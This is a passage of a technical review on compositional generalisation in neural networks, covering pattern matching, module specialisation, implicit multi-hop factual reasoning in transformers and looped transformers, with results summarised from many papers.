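They proved that two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right if representations are perfectly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent. But the networks' representations came close to additivity (an R² above 0.8) only after training on at least three quarters of the grid of combinations.

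Training on large collections of ordinary images helped only partly. When Uselis and colleagues assumed additivity, CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision models, scored above 90% on some properties and much lower on others. These correlations also don't show that additive representations cause good generalisation, since more varied data could produce both.

### Pattern matching and its limit

A network may handle new inputs without learning any general rule. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely enough to predict where it will fail. Two pieces of input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the answer.

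For example, "Imagine" and "Jealous Guy" have the same performer, John Lennon, so any question about the performer's spouse or mother has the same answer for both songs. A learner that learns this pattern can answer a new question about "Jealous Guy" by reusing the answer to the same question about "Imagine", without having to represent Lennon himself.

But one shared answer is weak evidence that two pieces are equivalent. A question about the performer's birthplace has the same answer for John Lennon's "Imagine" and Paul McCartney's "Maybe I'm Amazed", because both men were born in Liverpool. Chang and colleagues therefore count two pieces as k-equivalent only if they agree in at least k observed contexts and disagree in none. The k-coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from the training examples by repeatedly swapping k-equivalent pieces. It depends only on the data,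 so a researcher can compute it before training any network.

They tested this on a two-step task, f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables over 50 symbols. Random tables contain no other regularities, so pattern matching is almost the only way to generalise. With 10,000 training examples, transformers learned test items with many supporting contexts much faster than items with few. Accuracy on items outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. The amount of data needed to succeed on items within the coverage grows faster than the square of the number of symbols.

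Pattern matching works especially poorly when one input affects the answer by two routes. For example, x₂ might feed both into f₁ and directly into f₂. Two inputs can then have the same intermediate result but different answers, so a learner cannot treat them as interchangeable unless they also share x₂. A transformer trained for 36,000 epochs on nearly all possible combinations eventually reached 96% accuracy, but its representations grouped inputs by the intermediate result together with x₂ and showed no single representation of the intermediate result. Training on the intermediate step reduced the data required but did not fully solve this problem.

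Chang and colleagues point out that real tasks offer other ways to generalise. A learner might notice that a function gives the same result when its inputs are swapped, or reuse one operation in several positions. Coverage therefore limits pattern matching, but not necessarily these other kinds of generalisation.

### When a new sequence is an old function

In these lookup experiments, the two functions stay the same and only the inputs are new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) instead tested new sequences of functions. Its models receive a string of six letters and a list of functions to apply in order. "Direct" models learn to give only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also write out the string after each function.

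When each function was a random one-to-one substitution of letters, step-by-step models were nearly perfect on unseen sequences, while direct models got none right, even with just two functions in a sequence and 80% of all sequences in training.

Direct models seemed to do much better with ordinary functions such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. But different sequences of these functions often give the same result, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For example, sorting the letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as the reverse order, so a model that has learned one order has in effect learned the other.

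To measure its effect, they grouped sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs, either directly or through a chain of other sequences. Direct models were right 4% of the time when no test sequence shared a group with a training sequence, and 70% when every one did. When grouping required a 95% match instead, accuracy was 84% even with no shared groups, because many test sequences that were partly equivalent to training sequences counted as new.

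A sequence can therefore be new in name only, like the relabelled grammars that Woydt and colleagues found.

Pruthi and colleagues also turned the idea of support into a matter of degree, which they call module coverage. A function might appear in training but almost never in third place, and then often come third in the test. For sequences of k functions, they measure this mismatch as

D_pos = (1/k) Σ D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j)).

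T_j is the function in position j, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 when each function is as common in each position in training as it is in the test. As the result rose, accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step models, so writing out the steps does not remove the need for good coverage. A related measure compares how often each pair of functions appears side by side.

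They found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model, to predict the output of programs. The model improved mostly on programs for which the fine-tuning data included a different implementation of the same function. This evidence is weaker because real programs differ in many ways at once.

Pruthi and colleagues and Redhardt and colleagues reached opposite results for networks that answer directly, apparently because they used different kinds of task. The letter-substitution models failed completely even though random splits gave them good module coverage. In the hyperteacher, modules add up, so what a student learns about A from A + B also applies to A + C. In a chain of substitutions, the model has to produce an intermediate string and then apply the next function to it, and a direct model gets no training on that string. Varied data may therefore be enough when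 the parts add up, but the chains also needed training on the steps.

### Building the modules in

If training often fails to find the modules, giving the network separate modules from the start may be only a partial remedy. Both teachers in the hyperteacher example are perfectly modular, and a student with the same design could still learn the wrong C and D. This is why Schug and colleagues needed connected support even for modular students.

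*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem in linear networks, which are simple enough that one can calculate the whole course of training. One of its tasks has eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. Each object also has its own position, which identifies it. The network has to produce some actions that depend on the shared features and others that are unique to the object.

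A network could learn the shared part from very few examples. Three randomly chosen objects provide enough information 57% of the time, and four do 91% of the time. But the identity numbers also predict every action in the training data, and a network that relies on them needs to train on all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that ordinary linear networks do not learn the clean solution in any of the datasets they considered. Gradient descent first learns the patterns that account for most of the relationship between inputs and outputs, and in these datasets those patterns mix the shared features with the identity numbers. Modular networks can learn the clean solution only when their modules perfectly separate the shared features and actions from everything else. The theory agreed with experiments in which nonlinear networks labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

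Separate modules do not learn separate jobs by themselves because the training signal usually measures only their joint output. If a network adds the outputs of two modules, raising one output and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the total and the error unchanged. Training therefore does not favour the version in which one module handles shape and the other handles colour. It also adjusts both modules at once, so each becomes fitted to the other and may fail when combined with a different module.

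Jarvis and colleagues point to earlier systems with the same problem. Neural module networks, which arrange modules differently for each question, needed strong additional constraints during training before the modules specialised in useful ways. Two other modular designs worked consistently only when each module was combined with the same modules as in training. Jarvis and colleagues also cite Mittal and colleagues (2022) on how difficult it is to find the right modules through learning.

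Modules are more useful when the designer assigns each one a job. Camposampiero and colleagues considered vision systems with a separate network for each labelled property, which can require 600% more parameters. Their design, which builds in similar structure, needed only 16% more parameters and improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard models. But the designer has to know the relevant properties in advance and have labels for them.

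Another option is to restrict the size and wiring of the network. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines small networks that each draw a single image, such as a skull, by calculating the colour of each pixel from its position. The images came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites while a program altered the networks that drew them. Some of these networks have very tidy internals, but ordinary gradient descent can produce almost the same picture with a much messier network.

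To measure tidiness, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights that could be changed without losing the subject. It peaked at a particular number of layers for each image and dropped quickly with more or fewer. The score also depended on how the units were connected. Removing units that closely duplicated others left networks with scores above zero, while three standard methods of removing connections left networks of the same size with scores of zero.

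They argue that tidy solutions become a vanishing share of all solutions as a network gets wider or deeper than it needs. Their proof gives an upper limit on this share, which helps explain why tidy solutions would be rare in large networks. The proof does not support their further claim that almost all solutions are tidy at the best size, because that would require a lower limit.

The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that larger hyperteacher students generalise better. The Picbreeder score measures whether a picture survives small changes to the network, and Do and colleagues did not test new combinations. A network that draws only one skull never has to reuse its parts in another picture, so its training data does little to encourage keeping them separate. But when Do and colleagues trained one network on three images,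 its internals became more tangled.

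## Chained factual questions answered in one forward pass

In the letter-substitution experiments, networks that answered directly failed even on new chains of two functions. Chained factual questions also depend on an unwritten intermediate result, yet small transformers can learn to answer questions of up to four hops in one forward pass. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data this takes.

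### Training data for two, three and four hops

Yao and colleagues invented 500 people and arranged them in five groups of 100. Each person is linked to 20 randomly chosen people in the next group, one for each of 20 relations such as "instructor" or "teacher". The training text contains all these facts ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert"), along with questions and their answers, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

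The network has the same basic design as GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, but starts from random weights. It has to give the answer as the next token, so it cannot write the instructor's name first. Yao and colleagues tested it on questions they had kept out of training and counted accuracy above 80% as success.

All the questions start from the same 100 people, so there are 100 × 20^k possible questions with k hops. For two hops, Yao and colleagues trained the network on half of them, or 20,000 questions, and it got 99.9% of the test questions right. For longer chains, they tried 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 times that many training questions, when enough questions existed.

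| Hops | Possible questions | Largest budget that failed | Smallest budget that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | none tested | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (12.5%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 (6.25%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

The number of training questions needed rises steeply with each added hop, though they make up a smaller share of all possible questions. Accuracy rises abruptly as data is added. Doubling the three-hop data from 100,000 to 200,000 questions raised accuracy from 4.9% to 94.6%, and doubling the four-hop data from one million to two million raised it from 6.3% to 100%.

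These budgets are far apart, so "10 times the data for three hops and 100 times for four" is only a rough result. The real threshold could be between 5 and 10 times for three hops, and between 50 and 100 times for four. Yao and colleagues also never tried fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. If 10,000 had been enough, all these multiples would double. They describe the growth as exponential, but the curve has only three points. A smaller dataset with 250 people and 10 relations shows a similar pattern, with budgets of 5 and 20 times the base, also from three points.

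Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed the same multiples on the smaller dataset. Starting from the original GPT-2 weights, trained on ordinary text, did not reduce the multiples either.

Yao and colleagues think the main difficulty is the number of possible relation sequences, rather than the number of facts in each chain. To test this, they used the same first relation and the same second relation in every four-hop question. The network then needed only 20,000 questions. But this test isn't decisive, because the network can learn where the two fixed relations lead from each of the 100 starting people as a single fact. It then has fewer hops to carry out as well as fewer sequences to learn.

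### The effect of a curriculum

Training on a curriculum, with easier questions before harder ones, considerably reduced the data needed. The network trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions, and finally on two-, three- and four-hop questions together. It reached perfect accuracy on four-hop questions after training on 100,000 of them, which is 5 times the base budget. Without the curriculum it needed 100 times the base budget, or two million. The curriculum also included 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, which brings its total to 232,000, less than an eighth of two million.

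Mixing the same easy and hard questions from the start gave only modest gains, and four hops still required two million four-hop questions. Both methods used the same number of training steps, so the curriculum's advantage came from the order of the questions. Yao and colleagues found that the lower layers first learned to compute the early hops, and that later stages of the curriculum built on this. Without a curriculum, the network has to learn the whole chain at once. Theorists have since proved results about similar curricula in simpler settings.

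The curriculum result is also better evidence that the network learned to chain facts. There are 20^4, or 160,000, possible sequences of four relations. Two million training questions include each sequence about 12 times on average, with different starting people, so most test questions apply a familiar sequence to a new person. This is easier than the letter-substitution experiments, which tested new sequences of functions. The 100,000 questions used with the curriculum cannot cover all 160,000 sequences, so roughly half of the test questions must have used a four-relation sequence that the network had never seen in full, and it still answered them correctly.

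### Layer-by-layer lookup

To find out how the network answers, Yao and colleagues trained linear decoders on its internal activity to identify the people along the chain. At the last token before the answer, the decoders could recover the person reached at each of the four hops.

As with the image classifiers, however, a network may not be able to use information that a decoder can read from it. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) could read the bridge entity from the internal activity of a similar eight-layer network in 92% of cases while the network was still memorising its training questions and could not yet answer new ones.

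Yao and colleagues therefore also used activation patching, which involves copying part of the network's internal activity from one question into its run on another and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer falls. They chose pairs of questions whose chains differed at only one hop. Changing the first bridge entity mattered mainly in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later hops depended on higher layers. The network was looking up one person after another in successive layers.

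If each hop needs its own layers, a shallow network should have too few for questions with many hops. Yao and colleagues tested this on the smaller dataset, with enough training questions for a 12-layer network to succeed. On two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 31% with two layers to 96% with three. On three-hop questions, it rose from 55% with three layers to 100% with four, and on four-hop questions, from 83% with four layers to 95% with five.

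They also proved that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops, under one important assumption. Where the network directs its attention must not depend on which person the question is about. For some sets of relations, the network then needs

L ≥ k/(8pdH).

The network has L layers, each with H attention heads, or separate attention operations. It has d numbers for each position in the text, and every number inside the network has p bits of precision. The number of hops, k, can be at most two less than the number of people.

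The proof compares how much information about the relations can reach the end of the question with how much is needed to answer it. The relations come before the person's name, and each token in this kind of transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the computation on the relation words is the same whichever person is named. The last four tokens, starting with the name, can receive information about the relations only through attention. Each head can pass at most pd bits to each of these tokens in each layer, for a total of 4LpdH bits. These bits must identify the whole chained function, which specifies the right answer for every possible starting person. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains of k steps can produce at least (3/2)^k different functions. Distinguishing between these takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be at least k/2, and rearranging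 this gives the bound.

However, the bound is far too weak to explain the experiments. GPT-2 small has d = 768 and H = 12, so with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, and the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The theorem shows that a network of fixed size cannot handle chains of unlimited length, but the evidence that four hops need about four or five layers comes from the tests with shallow networks.

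It is also unclear whether the assumption about attention is necessary. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way for attention that depends on the person to make the task easier, but they have not proved that it can't. A widely believed conjecture in complexity theory implies that depth must grow even without the assumption, but it doesn't establish how fast.

### Facts that never appeared in a chain

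In these experiments, the training questions used almost every fact in the position where the test needed it. In an earlier experiment without this coverage, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on single facts and two-hop questions (*Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*). The networks learned to answer new two-hop questions only after training far beyond the point where they fitted the training data, a delay called grokking.

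Wang and colleagues presented 5% of the facts only individually, never in two-hop questions. The networks learned these facts but could not combine them, even after grokking. On another task, which required comparing entities instead of chaining facts, the networks could apply what they had learned to such facts.

A likely reason is that the network looks up the first hop in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. A fact learned only in isolation may not be available to the upper layers. Ye and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained for longer. Their network eventually learned to use isolated facts as the first hop of a new question, but never as the second. They then excluded certain facts from the second position in all the training questions. The network failed on test questions that needed those facts second, although it handled the same facts in the first position.

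Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar failure with facts written in ordinary English. They invented short biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person a birthday, a city of birth, other attributes, one friend and one enemy. For some people, the initial training text also included two-hop statements, such as when the person's friend was born. For the others, it included only single facts.

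Karmim and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on questions about three quarters of the people in the first group. It correctly answered up to 76% of the two-hop questions about the rest of that group. It never scored above 2% on two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement, even though the version that reached 76% recalled 82% of the single facts about them. Three-hop accuracy was 1% or 2% for both groups, but none of the added text went beyond two hops.

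Accuracy also depended on the form of the two-hop statements. It stayed at 2% with statements that named the bridge entity alone, without other forms. Statements that left the bridge entity out, as the test questions do, raised accuracy to 54%, or 71% when Karmim and colleagues wrote them in a structured database format. Training on text that spells out every step can therefore fail to teach a network to answer without writing out the steps.

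Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can chain facts about an entity only if it encountered that entity in composed statements during pretraining. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, suggest that this requirement is too strong. They repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with 200 entities and 20 relations, but also showed the network each single fact with a meaningless placeholder, which moved the fact to the position where the second hop appears in a two-hop question. The network eventually answered two-hop questions built from facts it had never seen in a chain.

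This worked only if the facts that did appear in chains had the same placeholder format and training also included two-hop questions. The network therefore had to learn how to chain facts from some examples and practise every fact in a form that its second lookup could use, but it did not have to see every fact in a chain. Venuto and Venuto have shown this only for two hops and invented symbols, so such training may be much harder to arrange with ordinary text.

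### Teaching new facts to a trained model

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether pretrained large language models can combine facts they have just learned. They were interested partly because a model that has to write down its reasoning would be easier to monitor.

Researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each pair can be combined to answer a two-hop question, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts and then had to answer the two-hop question.

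The models did well when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they could not. In the two models where Balesni and colleagues could check, the models assigned the correct answers no more probability than answers taken at random from other test questions.

One possible explanation is that a model stores the second fact in a lower layer than the first, so it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Biran and colleagues had found signs of this problem in ordinary pretrained models. When they copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, they recovered correct answers to as many as 66% of the questions a model had got wrong.

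Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but this did not help. They had reason to doubt that order fully explained the problem, since facts spread randomly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time. Adding a training signal that encouraged the model to represent the bridge entity did not help either. The model learned to represent it for the training questions but not for new ones.

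Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions when both new facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence that the model performed two lookups because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, it can learn to connect Russ and Showing directly.

Llama 3 could sometimes combine a new fact with a familiar one. Balesni and colleagues taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the familiar ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It had not simply memorised the answers, because no earlier document could have linked this invented person to Scala's creator.

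It is not clear why one familiar fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both facts are new, the model learns "Hay" separately as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. The internal representation that makes it output "Hay" may not work for looking up Hay's birthplace.

### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to solve this problem in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They trained networks on single facts and also on examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so that the input "Hay" gives the output "Hay". They called this an identity bridge.

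When the first hop had only one possible relation, networks trained this way answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly without having seen any two-hop examples. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine, including in small networks built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified model and training procedure, that two-hop reasoning succeeds with these identity examples and fails without them.

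But the networks may be answering without carrying out two lookups. Lin and colleagues got similar results from a much simpler model, which adds up the scores that each word of the question gives to every possible answer. Training on identity examples makes this model treat Russ somewhat like Hay, so Russ's name also raises the score of Hay's birthplace. The relation "birthplace" raises the scores of places in general, so the correct place gets the highest total without the model first identifying Russ's spouse.

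This fails when there are more relations. Suppose the question could be about the birthplace of Russ's spouse or of his teacher. Russ's name now raises the scores of both places. The word "spouse" has to separate the two scores, but it adds the same amount to a given place whoever the question is about, so it cannot pick out the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

Lin and colleagues also found direct links between subject and answer when fine-tuned language models answered two-hop questions correctly. The 20% that Balesni and colleagues found may therefore arise partly because Nadia's name took on some of Scala's associations. The model would still be combining two facts it learned separately, but not by the step-by-step lookup that Yao and colleagues found. Venuto and Venuto also tried identity examples without two-hop questions in their setting with 20 relations, and found no generalisation.

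A similar dispute concerns ordinary pretrained models. On the layer-by-layer account, the bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer can become readable first. The sequence seen in Yao and colleagues' networks may therefore not apply to large models. These models could still perform two lookups, since information can be readable before or after the model uses it.

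### Large models in 2026

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models chain real facts without written reasoning. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover one to six hops. One example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The models were versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of large open models, and each was tested only on questions for which it knew every individual fact.

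When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions correctly. None scored above 12% on questions with four or more hops. Some of the two-hop successes may come from shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed questions whose starting entity and answer were directly linked in Wikidata, but the two could still appear together in the kind of text that Yang and colleagues searched.

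The models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced all the names with invented ones and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains that used the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly, but the best score on six-hop questions was 29%. When the prompt used the real names, the models could also use their memory, and six-hop accuracy was between 36% and 71%.

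But a prompt does not always make two hops easy. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, with about three connections per point. The same three families could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40%. Twelve other open models showed the same pattern. A Wikidata question names the link to follow at each step, whereas here the model has to choose a route and make sure the point it reaches is not also a direct neighbour.

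Models with less training can fail even when the question shows which facts to combine. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None of them reliably did better than guessing among the three years, and changing the wording or the architecture did not help.

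## Reusing the same layers to reason for more steps

Standard transformers struggle to use a fact as the second hop if they learned it only in isolation. This is probably because each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use facts stored only in the lower ones.

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. If f is the block and h(r) is the network's internal activity after r loops, then

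h(r+1) = f(h(r)).

Given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the block can work out in the first loop that the performer is Lennon. The second loop starts from activity that contains both Lennon and the word "spouse", so the block can look up Yoko Ono in the same weights it uses to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". Four layers looped eight times do about as much computation as a 32-layer network, with an eighth of the layer weights.

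### Chaining facts that training never chained

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 200 kinds of relation. During training, a random 5% of the facts appeared only individually, while the rest also appeared in 273,600 two-hop questions. The hardest test used nearly 2,000 two-hop questions that combined only facts from that 5%.

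Each network ran a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one loop, which makes it an ordinary transformer, the network failed completely on the unused facts. With two loops, it had some success, but only after about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data). With four loops, it needed about 2,000 epochs and less time overall, even though each epoch took more computation.

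An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers looped twice, never got any of these questions right. Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's own output layer to its intermediate activity. They could read the bridge entity only from about the seventh layer onwards, which left almost no layers for the second lookup.

The looped networks learned in three stages. The four-loop network first memorised its training questions, in about 100 epochs. Much later, it began to answer new questions about facts it had seen in chains, the same grokking that Wang and colleagues had found in ordinary transformers. It started to chain facts it had not seen in chains only after it was nearly perfect on these questions. Kohli and colleagues put this last stage at around 10,000 epochs, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,000 they give for the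 same network elsewhere. By either figure, reaching it took at least 20 times as much training as memorisation.

Venuto and Venuto got an ordinary transformer to chain unused facts without looping, by also training it on every fact in the position of the second hop. When they left some of the unused facts out of this extra training, the network generalised only partially. A looped network doesn't need the extra training because both hops use the same weights.

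### A bridge entity in the wrong form

In a stricter test, sharing weights was not enough for a network to reliably combine facts it had seen only individually in training. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, invented two separate groups of 500 entities. They trained a network on all the facts about both groups, but on two-hop questions about only the first. With two loops, the network correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group but only 8.3% of those about the second.

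The problem arose after the first lookup. After one loop, the network's output layer already gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both groups. A transformer's first loop receives each name as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers representing it. The second loop instead received activity that only weakly resembled the bridge entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means two lists point in the same direction). Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar mismatch in ordinary language models.

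Fu and colleagues then replaced the activity at this point with a roughly equal mix of that activity and the embedding of the most probable name. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for both groups, with no further training. This is strong evidence that the network had already learned both facts and how to chain them, and that the form of the intermediate result had limited its accuracy.

DiscoLoop builds this correction into a new design of the same name, which reached near-perfect accuracy on the same task. The gain was much smaller in a language model with 440 million parameters, where the design raised the average score on seven standard benchmarks from 49.3 to 50.5.

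It is unclear why plain looping did so much better for Kohli and colleagues. They kept only 5% of facts out of chains, compared with half here, and their training data had about seven two-hop questions per fact, compared with one here.

### Longer chains than in training

If a network has learned a reusable step, repeating that step more times should let the network follow longer chains. Kohli and colleagues at first seemed to find this when networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80.

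But when Kohli and colleagues swapped in activity from other questions, the answer to a 60-hop question depended mainly on the last few relations. In their data, different entities could lead to the same one, as many songs lead to one performer. Chains from different starting points therefore tend to merge, and after enough hops the network can guess the answer without knowing where the chain began. They rebuilt the data with 200 entities and 10 relations, so that no relation leads two entities to the same one. Chains can then never merge, and the results became much more modest.

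They trained these networks on a curriculum, adding chains one hop longer each time accuracy on the current length reached 95%. An ordinary four-layer transformer got no further than two or three hops. Networks with six loops handled 13 hops, and those with seven and eight loops both handled 16. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers did better than the four-layer one, but worse than looped networks of the same total depth.

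Varying the number of loops during training helped further. One network, trained with a random number of loops between two and eight for each batch of examples, reached more than 90% accuracy on 22-hop questions. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but few more to master chains of up to 19. This suggests that finding the repeatable computation is harder than extending it to longer chains.

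With the same number of loops as in training, none of the networks could handle chains longer than those they were trained on. Extra loops at test time let the six-loop network handle 17 hops and the eight-loop network 24, but didn't help networks trained with four loops or fewer.

The eight-loop network had also trained on longer chains, so Kohli and colleagues repeated the comparison with every network trained on chains of up to 12 hops. The six-loop network then reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop network and the one with varied loops both reached 19. Varying the loops did not make the network extrapolate further than the eight-loop network from the same data, so its main benefit is that the network can learn longer chains.

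### When extra loops damage the answer

Extra loops help only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between a network's score for the correct answer and its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The gap grew with each loop up to a peak, then shrank steadily, a decline they call overthinking. This happened at every chain length, but longer chains had lower peaks, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. The gap shrank more slowly in the network trained with varied loops, but that network also gained nothing beyond about 15 loops.

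This likely happens because training rewards the network for having the right answer after the last loop but doesn't teach it to preserve that answer if the loops continue. Feeding the original question back in at every loop had reduced overthinking in other work, but it did not solve the problem here.

Another option is to stop in time. An earlier rule stops when the network's probabilities for the possible answers barely change from one loop to the next, but this often stopped too early, while the network was still unsure. Kohli and colleagues added a second condition:

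KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) < 0.01 and H(p_t) < 3.

Here p_t is the probabilities after loop t. The KL term measures how much they have changed, and the entropy H measures how uncertain the prediction is. With both conditions, the network used more loops for longer chains and was more accurate.

Repeating the same weights can also make training unstable. If a block enlarges a number by 10% each time, 40 loops multiply it by about 45. Kohli and colleagues therefore set certain weights to zero at the start, so that the block initially passes its input through unchanged. When they used ordinary random starting weights instead, results varied widely across five runs of a five-loop network. One run could not handle longer chains at all, one handled them without overthinking, and three handled them to varying degrees but then overthought.

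### What each loop computes

All these tests require the network to recall facts from its weights. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) put the facts in the prompt, so the network did not have to store them. The prompt lists the links of a 16-point cycle in random order, and the network has to name the point a given number of links from the start. The study compared four layers looped eight times with 32 separate layers, in five training runs each.

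The result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.001, the looped network solved the task in all five runs and the 32-layer network in none. At 0.0003, the looped network succeeded five times and the 32-layer network four times, and at 0.0001 each succeeded once. The 32-layer network also succeeded twice at 0.001 when it was trained on predictions from three intermediate layers as well as the final one. It can therefore represent a solution, but it learns one less reliably than the looped network does.

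Even this may overstate the benefit of sharing weights, because only the looped network started with the zeroed weights that had made such a difference for Kohli and colleagues. Those weights could explain part of its advantage at the high learning rate. The looped network was also unreliable on harder problems. On cycles of 32 points, it mastered the first six hops in one run but at most one hop in the other two. The 32-layer network never got past one hop.

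Sesodia and colleagues also tracked where each intermediate point became readable. With enough loops, the looped network usually advanced about one hop per loop. A network with only four loops of eight layers completed several hops in each loop and still reached the answer eight hops away. In the successful 32-layer network, by contrast, a decoder could read only the starting point in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions, and then all four points became readable within the next five layers.

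To check whether the looped network used these intermediate points, they replaced its activity partway through with activity from a question about the same cycle but a different starting point. When they made the swap late enough, the network continued from the new position and gave the other question's answer.

### Looping in language models

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested looping on ordinary text. They trained a 24-layer, billion-parameter language model on 250 billion tokens, along with smaller models that repeat their layers to reach the same depth. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows give average scores in percent.

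| | 24 layers | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 4 layers, run six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.40 | 8.16 | 7.90 | 8.79 |
| Facts from memory | 11.2 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Questions about a given text | 33.9 | 26.9 | 30.8 | 26.2 |
| Maths word problems | 29.3 | 26.7 | 34.3 | 24.8 |
| Tracking variables | 47.5 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 56.9 |

The last row includes short chains such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". In this row, a network that runs four layers six times beat the full 24-layer model, although it was far worse at recalling facts. This makes sense because the prompt contains all the information needed to solve the chain, whereas recalled facts have to be stored in the weights, and a looped model has fewer weights. Answering a two-hop question from memory requires both abilities, so the gain in chaining may not outweigh the loss of facts.

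As a possible compromise, Saunshi and colleagues kept 24 separate layers but added a training penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. Perplexity stayed about the same, at 7.38, while the maths score rose to 36.4 and the variable-tracking score to 57.2. Recall of facts also improved slightly. With a weaker penalty, the variable-tracking score fell to 42.5, so the effect is not entirely dependable.

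Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimate that running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks for predicting text. Four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks but take as much computation as four. Looping also makes answers slower, because the loops have to run one after another. In the standard design, memory use grows with the number of loops, because the model stores separate attention data for each one (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

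The best-known large example is Huginn, from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Running more loops at test time improved its results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to about the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model uses. Kohli and colleagues note that Huginn and Ouro, a later looped model, often outperform larger models without loops.

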